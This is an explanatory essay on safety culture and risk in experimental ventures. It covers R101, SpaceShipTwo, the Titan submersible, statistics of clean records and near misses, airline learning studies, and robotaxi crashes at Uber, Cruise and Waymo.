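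Before the court's report was published, the Press Association's *Damaged in Storm* carried a newspaper leak predicting that the court would clear Thomson and the ministry of blame. The report did not hold any individual responsible or say who should have resisted the pressure to depart, but it did say that R101 would not have started that evening if "reasons of public policy" had not made departure seem highly desirable.

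*Flight Testing the Titanic* (2015) examines the loss of the airship R101 as a modern flight tester would. Testers usually change one condition at a time, starting with the mildest. R101's managers combined the airship's first rough weather since its alterations, a speed trial that was still to be done, a voyage to another continent and a cabinet minister in a single flight. Needing a certificate did not stop them, because the ministry that issued it had also built the airship and wanted it to leave.

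### SpaceShipTwo and the law of informed consent

SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane that the Californian company Scaled Composites built and tested for Virgin Galactic. By 2014 about 700 people had put down money for a flight to the edge of space, at prices of up to $250,000. A carrier aircraft released the plane at altitude, and the plane's own rocket took it the rest of the way. The pilots slowed the descent by unlocking the tail and swinging it upwards, a manoeuvre called feathering.

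On 31 October 2014 the plane broke up over the Mojave Desert about 13 seconds after release. The co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, had unlocked the tail at about Mach 0.8, although the procedure was to wait until Mach 1.4. The force of the air then pushed the tail up. Alsbury died, and the pilot was seriously injured.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, gave the probable cause as Scaled's failure to consider and guard against the possibility that a single human mistake could destroy the vehicle. Time pressure, vibration and forces that Alsbury had not recently experienced made the mistake more likely. According to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceShipTwo mishap due to pilot error and company training oversight* (2015), Scaled had analysed how pilots might mishandle a malfunction but not how they might cause one. PBS's *Investigators rule catastrophic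 structural failure resulted in 2014 Virgin Galactic crash* quotes Robert Sumwalt, a member of the board, as saying the company had "put all their eggs in the basket of the pilots doing it correctly". Amalberti and colleagues expect an industry to give up this reliance on individual skill as it becomes safer.

The FAA, which regulates private spaceflight as well as aviation, had let Scaled fly under an experimental permit and waived its own requirement for an analysis of hazards from human error. According to the NTSB summary on SpaceRef, the FAA granted the waiver without understanding whether Scaled's other precautions would protect against a single catastrophic mistake. SpaceNews reported that the board also criticised the agency's space office for rushing the permit.

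American law gives spaceflight passengers far less protection than airline passengers. The FAA can make rules to protect people on the ground, but since 2004 the law has barred almost all rules to protect the people aboard. The agency can restrict a design or practice only after that design or practice has killed or seriously injured someone aboard, or nearly done so. Congress intended this "learning period" to last eight years but has extended it repeatedly. In May 2024 it moved the end date to 1 January 2028. A presidential order of August 2025 told officials to loosen launch licensing but did not change that date.

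The law relies on informed consent instead of safety standards. A company must give each passenger the signed warning that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, along with a written account of the known hazards and the vehicle's safety record, and must answer any questions. It must make these disclosures before taking payment or agreeing to fly the person. A company with only an experimental permit may not carry anyone for pay.

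Virgin Galactic took over the testing and added a device to stop pilots unlocking the tail too early. The company flew its first commercial passengers in June 2023, nearly nine years after the accident.

### Titan

OceanGate, a small company in Washington State, built the submersible *Titan* to take people to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down. Deep-diving submersibles normally have a spherical hull of steel or titanium, but *Titan*'s was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium domes at the ends, which made it lighter and gave it room for five people. It imploded during a dive on 18 June 2023, killing all five aboard, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting.

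The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) traces how OceanGate came to operate without outside checks. The company had planned to submit *Titan* to a classification society, a private body that reviews a vessel's design and witnesses its tests. It dropped the plan in 2018, and an industry acquaintance recalled that Rush called the process "too expensive" and "not doable". Dozens of specialists signed a letter warning Rush that his "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe and harm the whole industry. Their professional society never formally sent it, but Rush obtained a copy. OceanGate later described *Titan* on its website as experimental. It argued that classification could not ensure safety because it did not check how operators behaved from day to day. That is true, but it is a reason to do more than classification requires.

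OceanGate dismissed two senior employees after they raised concerns about its first hull. In January 2018 the director of marine operations reported visible gaps and separated layers in pieces cut from the hull, and the company dismissed him within days. He complained to the federal workplace-safety agency but dropped the complaint after OceanGate sued him. In 2019 the director of engineering, who had designed the hull, refused to approve an expedition after a colleague found a crack in it. OceanGate dismissed him too, but it cancelled the expedition and eventually scrapped the hull.

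The table lists the main tests of *Titan*'s hulls before the first voyage to the *Titanic*.

| Date | What OceanGate tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | One-third scale model | Imploded at about 4,200 m |
| 2018–19 | First full-size hull, 49 dives | Cracking noises, then a visible crack |
| 2020 | Two one-third scale models of a new design | Neither could withstand the pressure at 3,800 m |
| 2021 | Final hull, four tests in a pressure chamber | Survived pressures equivalent to 3,875–4,250 m |
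| 2021 | Final hull, 11 dives at sea | None deeper than 170 m |

After the 2020 failures, OceanGate changed how it made the hull and went straight to full size without testing another model. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in 2026, says normal practice would be to put full-scale hulls through hundreds or even thousands of pressure cycles. By the calculation used earlier for test programmes, four successful dives would rule out only a failure rate worse than about 1 in 2, even if every dive carried the same risk. The hull probably weakened with each dive, so early successes were even weaker evidence that later dives would be safe.

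Rush relied on sensors to make up for this. Strain gauges measured how the hull deformed, and microphones monitored it for the sound of breaking fibres. But *Titan* could need three and a half hours to surface and let everyone out, and the Canadian investigators point out that nobody had established how much warning the microphones would give.

On 15 July 2022, as *Titan* surfaced from its eightieth numbered dive, the people inside heard a loud bang. OceanGate told staff and customers that the hull had shifted in its metal frame. Rush looked at the data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." *Titan* made three more dives that summer, two of them to the *Titanic*'s depth. The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) explains that OceanGate plotted strain against time, which hid a change that a plot against depth would have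 revealed. After that summer's dives, the company left *Titan* uncovered in a Newfoundland car park for more than six months, including much of the winter. It did not reply to a $1,750 quotation for a cover.

Rush had said in advance that if the hull became noisy again after a quiet period, the sensors would be giving ample warning of danger. *Titan* became quiet during 2021 and much noisier in 2022. OceanGate therefore ignored its own test for danger. By the 2023 season the post of director of engineering was vacant. The Coast Guard believes Rush left it empty so that nobody could block the expedition, but that is a guess about his motive. The company was also so short of money that it had asked staff to defer their pay, which could be another reason for the vacancy.

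OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists", although under American law anyone who pays for the trip is a passenger. The Coast Guard does not certify passenger submersibles to go deeper than 150 feet, but research vessels are exempt from most of its passenger rules, and the company had used similar labels for customers on earlier craft. An eight-day expedition cost $250,000, according to *OceanGate's Titan sub implosion was preventable* (Bahgat, 2025). Customers received a draft liability waiver by email, but OceanGate went through it with them and had them sign only after they had paid and travelled to the port. The 2023 waiver mentioned death and used the word "experimental" three times, but it could not make up for what the company had concealed. When OceanGate cancelled the 2019 expedition, it told customers that the support ship had withdrawn, and did not mention the crack.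 It also counted the scrapped hull's 49 dives in *Titan*'s total.

In August 2025 the Coast Guard called the deaths preventable. It blamed OceanGate's engineering, its neglect of the sensor data and a "toxic" workplace in which people feared dismissal if they objected. In October the NTSB gave a narrower probable cause, an inadequate engineering process. It listed weak regulations and the flawed analysis of the sensor data as contributing factors. The Canadian investigators added that Rush's power, groupthink and the loss of experts had distorted the company's view of risk.

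Witnesses disagreed about the company's culture. Some employees told the NTSB that OceanGate held frequent safety meetings and encouraged them to speak up, and those on the last expedition said small-boat transfers were the biggest hazard. Others said managers ignored warnings about the design. Both accounts may be accurate, since a company can work to prevent everyday injuries and still accept an unmeasured risk of killing everyone aboard.

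### The case for light rules

There is a serious case for letting informed adults take such risks. Society allows people to climb dangerous mountains, and Starr's work suggested that people tolerate more danger when they choose it. Regulators who write standards before anyone knows how a new type of craft fails will probably copy them from older craft, and may forbid a better design or drive out small companies. Customers may also learn more from an honest "experimental" label than from a certificate issued by officials who do not understand the technology. Each trip adds to the experience that regulators need to write good standards.

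The Coast Guard's own report offers some support for this. Submersible owners told its investigators that limits such as the 150-foot rule stifled new ventures and might encourage companies to operate outside the law. Jason Neubauer, who chaired the inquiry, called for stronger oversight but also for "clear options" for companies exploring new concepts, according to the BBC's *Titan implosion that killed all five on board was 'preventable', says report*.

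R101 also lends some support to the case for a lighter regime, because it crashed despite having a certificate. But a lighter regime would have removed one of the few formal obstacles to Thomson's timetable, and an approving body with no stake in the departure might have insisted on the full-speed trial. The crew, who made up most of the dead, were aboard because it was their job, so "consent" describes their position poorly.

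Of the three cases, SpaceShipTwo best supports light rules. The experimental permit allowed Scaled to try an unusual design but barred paying passengers, so no customer was aboard when it failed. The case gives less support to the argument that spaceflight is too new to regulate. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's chairman, said that many of the safety issues arose from human factors rather than the novelty of spaceflight. Regulators did not need years of experience with space tourism to know that pilots sometimes move a lever too early. Other companies also need a record they can learn from, and the NTSB listed an incomplete commercial spaceflight database among the safety issues.

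*Titan* meets few of the conditions the case depends on. OceanGate correctly called the craft experimental but withheld facts that would have helped customers understand what that meant. It did not know how long the hull would last, so even an honest company could have told them only that the risk was unknown. Others could learn little from OceanGate's experience. Its maintenance records listed 12 incident reports, but it could not produce any of them for the Coast Guard. The risk also extended beyond the people who had agreed to it. Eleven ships and four aircraft joined the search, and one crew destroyed an underwater robot by sending it too deep.

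These cases support leaving designers some freedom, but they give little reason to rely on passengers' signed consent. American spaceflight rules require operators to disclose the risks before taking payment and bar them from carrying paying customers on craft with experimental permits. But the rules do not require an independent check that the vehicle is ready for passengers, which both R101 and *Titan* needed.

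### The ventures nobody investigated

Governments ordered these inquiries because people had died. R100, the privately built airship, flew to Canada and back in the summer of 1930, a few months after its first flight. Its outer cover tore on the way, but it arrived safely. No court examined whether its managers had also hurried. In 2012 the film director James Cameron reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench in a submersible that no classification society had certified, though he went alone. If OceanGate had retired *Titan* after the 2022 season, people might now cite it as proof that a small company could do without classification.

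Like the Shuttle investigations, these inquiries do not show how often organisations that skip tests or dismiss critics escape harm. A deadline, a confident leader and a shortage of money are common in new ventures, and many that succeed probably have all three. A few successes do not show that a practice is safe either. Blue Origin's *New Shepard* rocket made 14 flights with people aboard between July 2021 and August 2025 without a death. By the same calculation as before, that record rules out only a risk of more than about 1 in 5 that a flight would be fatal.

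Measuring the danger of carrying passengers in craft that are still experimental would require a list of all such ventures, however they ended, and a count of their trips. For submersibles, even the list of accidents is incomplete, because operators do not always report them, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada.

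## Statistics and experiments on learning from success, near misses and failure

Nobody has a full count of submersible dives, but every Shuttle flight is on record, so we can calculate how much evidence of safety the 24 safe flights before the loss of *Challenger* provided. Researchers have also studied what people and organisations actually conclude from successes, near misses and accidents. Some gave volunteers risky decisions to make, and others analysed years of accident records for launch companies and airlines.

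### What a clean record proves

The rule used earlier for test programmes, that *n* flights without a loss rule out only risks worse than about 3 in *n*, is an approximation. The exact 95 per cent bound comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the probability of such a record, equal to 0.05 and taking the *n*th root of both sides:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The shortcut 3/*n* comes from taking logarithms instead. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* must be about 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the shortcut to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For 24 flights the exact formula is better, giving 11.7 per cent, or about 1 in 9, while the shortcut gives 12.5 per cent.

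That figure is the highest risk that is plausible given the record. To get a best guess instead, Bayesian statisticians start with a prior, a set of weights for how plausible each value of *p* seemed before the first flight, and adjust the weights as results come in. A uniform prior gives every value from 0 to 1 the same weight. After *n* flights without a loss, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the best guess, the weighted average of *p*, is 1/(*n* + 2). For the Shuttle that is 1/26, or about 3.8 per cent.

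| Flights without a loss | Exact 95% upper bound | Shortcut, 3/*n* | Bayesian estimate, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% | 75% | 16.7% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.10% |

With the same weights, the chance of another 24 flights without a loss is 25/49, or roughly even. NASA planned 24 flights a year.

The Bayesian estimate depends heavily on the prior when the record is this short. A uniform prior implies an even chance of losing the vehicle on its first flight, which nobody at NASA believed. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives 2.0 per cent. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that of the usual priors meant to express ignorance, only the uniform prior and one other agree with the 3/*n* rule. *The Role of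 Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for building existing knowledge into the prior instead of assuming ignorance, since a deliberately cautious estimate can do harm when used in a later decision. Shuttle engineers could have based their prior on the failure rates of earlier rockets. But managers who sincerely believed the risk was 1 in 100,000 could have based theirs on that figure, and 24 flights would hardly have changed their estimate.

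When people expect failures to be rare, one failure is far stronger evidence than one success. The Shuttle's record of 24 safe flights, for example, was almost useless for settling the disagreement that Feynman found at NASA. The chance of completing those flights safely was 79 per cent if the engineers' estimate of 1 failure in 100 flights was right, and 99.98 per cent if the managers' estimate was right. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have ended up only 56 per cent confident in the managers' one. The loss on the twenty-fifth flight would then have moved the odds to nearly 800 to 1 in favour of the engineers' estimate.

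All these calculations assume a constant risk. O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*, a textbook, states that the 3/*n* rule requires independent trials with the same probability each time. NASA had several Shuttles, kept altering their parts and launched them in different weather. The early flights made the vehicle look more dangerous than it had become where engineers had since fixed a fault, and safer where managers had cut preparation time or conditions were harsher. *Challenger*'s last launch was much colder than any of the others, so the safe flights were weak evidence about that one. A statistician can model such changes only by assuming how much each of them mattered, and 24 flights without a loss cannot test that assumption.

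### How people judge a lucky escape

Counting losses also gives the same weight to a flight that barely survived and one on which nothing went wrong. Suppose a loss requires a hazard to arise and the last defence against it to fail, and an observer starts with a uniform prior for each probability. After 24 flights with no hazard, the estimated risk of a loss is 1/26 × 1/2, or 1.9 per cent a flight. If a hazard arose on six of those flights and the defence held every time, the estimate is 7/26 × 1/8, or 3.4 per cent. The near misses are some evidence that the defence works, but stronger evidence that it will often be needed. An observer who already knew how often the hazard arose would learn only about the defence, and could reasonably feel a little safer.

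In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which luck averted the failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after the near miss as after the success, and significantly worse only after the failure. They judged the manager by the result, although luck had made the difference between the near miss and the failure.

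In a second set of experiments, participants ran a simulated operation day by day and were given estimates of the chance of damage to the vehicle's wheels. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave both groups the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often and felt less at risk.

Surviving a hazard does suggest that it is survivable, but one escape should change a well-founded estimate very little. Somebody who puts a risk at 10 per cent because two of 20 earlier attempts failed should lower it only to 9.5 per cent after another success. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether these participants were simply learning from evidence, and concluded that they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability at all. Instead, the same probability felt less dangerous to them. Dillon and Tinsley suggest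 that people work out a probability by following rules but feel a risk by association, and that a near miss leaves pleasant associations. If so, an organisation could keep the correct figure in its risk assessments while its staff became steadily more comfortable with the risk.

Later experiments studied natural disasters instead of space missions. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argued in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that news of earlier near misses can lower people's perception of a risk when it should not. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, a press release on the research, both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss involving a flood or a possible hurricane. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article from an American association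 of workplace-health specialists, is more flattering to the profession, describing safety specialists as almost alone in routinely treating near misses as warnings. However, the results for experts in the 2011 research and for NASA staff in 2008 give reason to doubt that training protects people much from misreading near misses.

The details of a near miss affect how cautious people are afterwards. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which look like proof that the defences held, from "vulnerable" ones, which look like disasters that almost happened. AIHA reports that people take fewer precautions after a resilient near miss, but after a vulnerable one they take about as many as people who have heard of no near miss. Even a frightening near miss therefore seems to prevent complacency without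 making people more careful than they were before.

In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) examined why near misses can make people less cautious. They told some participants facing a hurricane about an earlier near miss that had done no harm. These participants were less likely to protect themselves than those who had heard nothing or had heard about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. Their general appetite for risk had not changed, but they had become more optimistic, which statistically accounted for the difference in precautions. In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether messages about the hazard could offset the effect.

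Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the near misses caused these differences. It is much less certain that engineers at work would respond the same way, because the participants decided alone about imaginary storms and missions, with little to lose. Engineers have colleagues who may disagree, records of past faults and weeks to think. But they also have deadlines and may see the same harmless fault dozens of times, so the effect could as easily be stronger at work as weaker.

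### Launch companies and the value of failure

Organisations usually improve with experience. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reproduces accident rates for large American airlines, and all eleven with figures for both periods had fewer accidents per departure in 1981–86 than in 1957–60. American Airlines, for example, went from 24.8 accidents per million departures to 3.8. But these rates do not show whether the airlines were learning from their safe flights or their accidents, or simply buying better aircraft.

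Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, related the later performance of the world's orbital launch organisations separately to their past successes and past failures, and found that they learned more effectively from failures. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) adds that the organisations lost knowledge gained from success more quickly than knowledge gained from failure, and that those that failed spectacularly often did better in the long run. Rocket launches suit such studies because they are public and failures are hard to hide.

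Part of the result can be explained without psychology. As the Shuttle arithmetic shows, a failure contains more information than a success when failures are uncommon. Failure also brings money and attention. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, recounts that after the *Columbia* accident a special commission went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, which no organisation does after a successful launch. A failure may also lead a company to redesign its rocket or ground it for years, and the next launches may then go better because of new hardware, with attitudes unchanged. Some organisations give up after failing, so those that remain to be counted may have been better from the start.

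The finding is awkward for a service that carries the public, because an airline cannot plan to learn from losing passengers the way launch companies can learn from losing satellites. It has to learn from test programmes, other companies' accidents and its own minor events.

### Why varied accidents taught airlines more

Haunschild and Sullivan asked whether some accidents teach more than others. They collected the 1,346 accidents and incidents that 310 American airlines had between 1983 and 1997. An incident was an event that affected or could have affected safety without seriously hurting anyone or badly damaging the aircraft. Two coders sorted the causes into 23 categories, and Haunschild and Sullivan measured their variety with the index

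−Σ *P*ᵢ ln *P*ᵢ,

where *P*ᵢ is the share of causes in category *i*. An accident with a single cause scores 0. One with two mechanical causes and a pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

Haunschild and Sullivan then used regression to relate each airline's yearly rate of accidents and incidents to the variety of causes in its previous three years, with more weight on recent years. They allowed for the airline's size, age and profits, the number and severity of its earlier events, and the accumulated experience of the whole industry. The average rate was 4.07 events per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within individual events was associated with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures. When they pooled the causes across all of an airline's events, an increase of one standard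 deviation in variety was associated with 1.66 fewer, or about two-fifths of the average rate. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of earlier events, whatever their causes, was associated with only about 0.2 fewer.

An airline executive gave an example of how this might work. In one accident, a pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft. In another within the same year, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. Either accident alone would have looked like one person's mistake. Because the two were so different, the airline looked for something they had in common, and found a culture that prized on-time departures. The statistics are consistent with this story, since airlines with more varied events later had fewer errors by pilots, maintenance staff and ground crews. Many errors of one kind did not reduce later errors of that kind,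 except where each event had only a single cause.

The pattern did not hold for the largest airlines. It was clearest in specialists, which Haunschild and Sullivan defined as airlines with few aircraft types. Airlines with mixed fleets improved as the industry accumulated miles, perhaps because they had departments to study other companies' accidents or because regulators watched them more closely. But Haunschild and Sullivan's separate estimate for these airlines was too imprecise to rule out a benefit from variety as large as the specialists'.

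Variety is also hard to separate from quantity, because an airline with more accidents usually has more kinds of cause. The correlation between the number of earlier events and the variety of their causes was 0.82. The recorded variety may also partly reflect how thorough the investigations were. A regulator that examined an airline closely would list more causes and might also force it to improve, even if the airline itself learned nothing. The study also does not show what airlines learn from success. An airline with no events in three years has no causes to measure, so the main analysis left out 929 of 2,710 yearly observations. Haunschild and Sullivan adjusted for the omission, but the missing observations cover the quiet periods in which, on the erosion view, caution should fade.

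### Near misses in real airlines

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used airline records, rather than laboratory experiments, to study how airlines learn from accidents and near misses. The data covered 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to a university release on Newswise. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning. The study compared each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between careful and careless airlines could not explain these results.

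Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a category they already recognised and they knew that events in that category had caused accidents before. Its example of a danger nobody had recognised is a landing at Burbank, California, in March 2000. The pilots of a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 made a steep, fast approach to a short runway. The same kind of approach had worked before, but this time the aircraft ran off the end, went through a metal blast fence and stopped near a petrol station.

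Airlines could argue that they cannot treat every error as an alarm, since Madsen says that 68 per cent of commercial flights involve at least one potentially hazardous error and hardly any of these lead to an accident. Perhaps airlines did not improve after the less obvious near misses because they had little to learn from them. We cannot tell from the regressions, and near misses are hard to interpret even with good data. In one month of surveillance at four airports, cited by Georgetown University, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times at Atlanta and six times at Minneapolis–St Paul. The researchers asked whether this meant that Atlanta was more dangerous or that its controllers were better at handling aircraft close together. The university's release says Atlanta's rate was 31 per cent higher, but its own figures give 8.3 close calls per 100,000 encounters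 between aircraft at Atlanta and 9.3 at Minneapolis. There were too few events for either comparison to mean much.

### Comparing the experiments with the records

The experiments can identify a cause, but only in individuals making decisions over a few minutes. The airline and launch studies follow real organisations for years, through changes of staff, equipment and regulation. The researchers could not assign accidents at random, and they could not directly observe culture or what people were thinking. They inferred learning from a falling accident rate, which could also fall because an airline retired its oldest aircraft.

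Despite these differences, both kinds of study found that responses to a near miss depended on whether the danger was obvious. Volunteers kept up their precautions when a near miss came with visible harm, and airlines improved after near misses they recognised as dangerous. Dillon and Tinsley worked on both, so the two findings are not fully independent. In the laboratory, harmless near misses made people take more risk. Airlines did not improve after such near misses, but the records do not show that they became less careful. The experiments therefore support the erosion view more directly, including Rasmussen's idea that people take a harmless shortcut as proof of safety, while the airline data show only that airlines did not learn from these near misses.

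Madsen and colleagues came closer to measuring culture in a study of two decades of anomaly reports from NASA's uncrewed missions. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that staff were better at recording near misses, and NASA used them more to improve its work, when leaders visibly supported safety and stressed the project's importance. Reporting was low around the time *Columbia* was launched. This fits the Shuttle inquiry's account of managers who treated foam strikes as routine maintenance, although *Columbia* carried a crew and the missions in the study did not.

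## Self-driving taxis: crash records and investigations

Robotaxis, driven by software with nobody at the wheel, are moving from testing into paid public service. The largest American fleet, Waymo's, covers about four million miles a week, so its accident record grows far faster than that of any rocket or submersible. Inquiries after serious crashes examined how managers ran Uber's programme and Cruise. Waymo publishes a detailed crash record, but outsiders know much less about how it makes decisions. With Uber, Cruise, Waymo and Tesla, part of the risk falls on pedestrians and other drivers who have not consented to it.

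### Uber's test cars in Arizona

Uber began testing in San Francisco in December 2016 without the permit California required. When the state revoked the cars' registrations, the company moved them to Arizona, which had no approval process for such tests. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Arizona officials had collected no safety information from any of the companies testing there.

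On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's modified Volvos killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from crosswalks, although it trained its operators to watch for them. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait one second at that point in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash.

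The operator behind the wheel was supposed to take over, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the collision.

Uber had already removed two other layers of protection. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests because the radars might interfere with each other. About five months before the crash, it also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A new tablet had made it easier to take notes on the software's behaviour, and smaller crews allowed Uber to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Their checks in the year before the crash caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban, so managers had reason to doubt it was working. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety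 manager despite having no experience in that field.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction. It named Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It criticised Arizona's oversight as well. Robert Sumwalt, by then the board's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

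The case fits Rasmussen's account of drift well. Uber turned off the automatic emergency braking for a technical reason and removed a crew member for an operational one. Both decisions relied on the remaining operator to stay attentive, and hardly anyone checked whether she did. Experience probably made her less attentive, since people monitor a machine less well the more rarely it fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. By the 3/*n* rule, 50,000 trips without a death show only that the risk of a death is probably below about 1 in 17,000 per trip. Uber also had warnings from 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, most of them minor, according to IEEE Spectrum.

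When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored the driver's gaze in real time and left the Volvo's automatic braking on, its engineers having solved the interference problem by changing a radar frequency. The company also set up a safety department under experienced staff, but it sold its whole self-driving unit in December 2020, before the new arrangements had been exposed to the pressures of a commercial service. Uber's earlier safety arrangements had failed during testing, so the decline in caution there cannot be explained by the demands of carrying paying passengers.

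### What Cruise told its regulators

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a separate permit for each stage, from testing with a driver to testing without one to commercial deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides when a company may carry passengers and charge them. Cruise, controlled by General Motors (GM), began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. On 10 August 2023 the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across the city at all hours, although city officials objected that the cars got in the way of fire crews. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet. By October the company was also running driverless cars in Phoenix, Austin and Houston.

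On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, but its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met officials the next day and tried to show them a video that included the dragging. According to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024), the video repeatedly froze because of a poor internet connection, and the staff did not mention what the officials had probably missed. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company stopped its cars nationwide.

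Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). They blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. EV InFocus' *Cruise criticism sounds warning to AV industry* quotes their description of the suspension as a "self-inflicted wound". In a close reading of the firm's report, the engineer Dan Luu highlights its finding that Cruise's leaders were "fixated" on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the original collision. The car had not caused that collision, but in defending it the leaders left out what it did afterwards.

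Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the lawyers concluded nobody at Cruise had meant to deceive regulators. Cruise paid for the inquiry, so this finding, the most favourable to the company, deserves the most caution. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false crash report, omitting the dragging, to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

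Nine senior people left Cruise, including the chief executive, and the company cut 24 per cent of its staff, according to Carscoops. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the crash may have been only one of its reasons.

The inquiry describes a risk culture in which managers treated the regulator as an opponent and did not see full disclosure as part of operating safely. It is less informative about whether Cruise had expanded faster than its software justified, because the lawyers focused on what the company did after the crash.

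### Waymo's slower path

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2017 it started giving members of the public rides in the suburbs of Phoenix, with safety drivers in the cars. Late that year it took the drivers out of some cars and used its own employees as passengers. It began charging for rides in December 2018, still mostly with safety drivers, and opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020. It followed similar stages in San Francisco, where employees rode without a driver before the public did.

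Growth has since been fast. Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles without a human driver 14 years after the project began, with two collisions of the kind that people normally report to the police. It passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that it was serving 13 metropolitan areas by September. It completed 1.53 million rides in California alone that month, according to state figures cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

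The table gives the main comparisons that Waymo publishes for the 271.3 million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's crash data come from the reports that every operator of driverless cars must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. The data for human drivers come from police reports in the same counties. Waymo's researchers exclude freeways, give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and count crashes regardless of fault. They also raise the human injury rate because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's injury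 rate would still be about 74 per cent lower than the human rate. The serious-injury comparison has no such correction. It is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58, a gap too large for chance to plausibly explain.

The choice of benchmark matters more for comparisons between cities. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90 per cent below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 65 per cent below it in Los Angeles. Most of this difference comes from the benchmark, which is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86.

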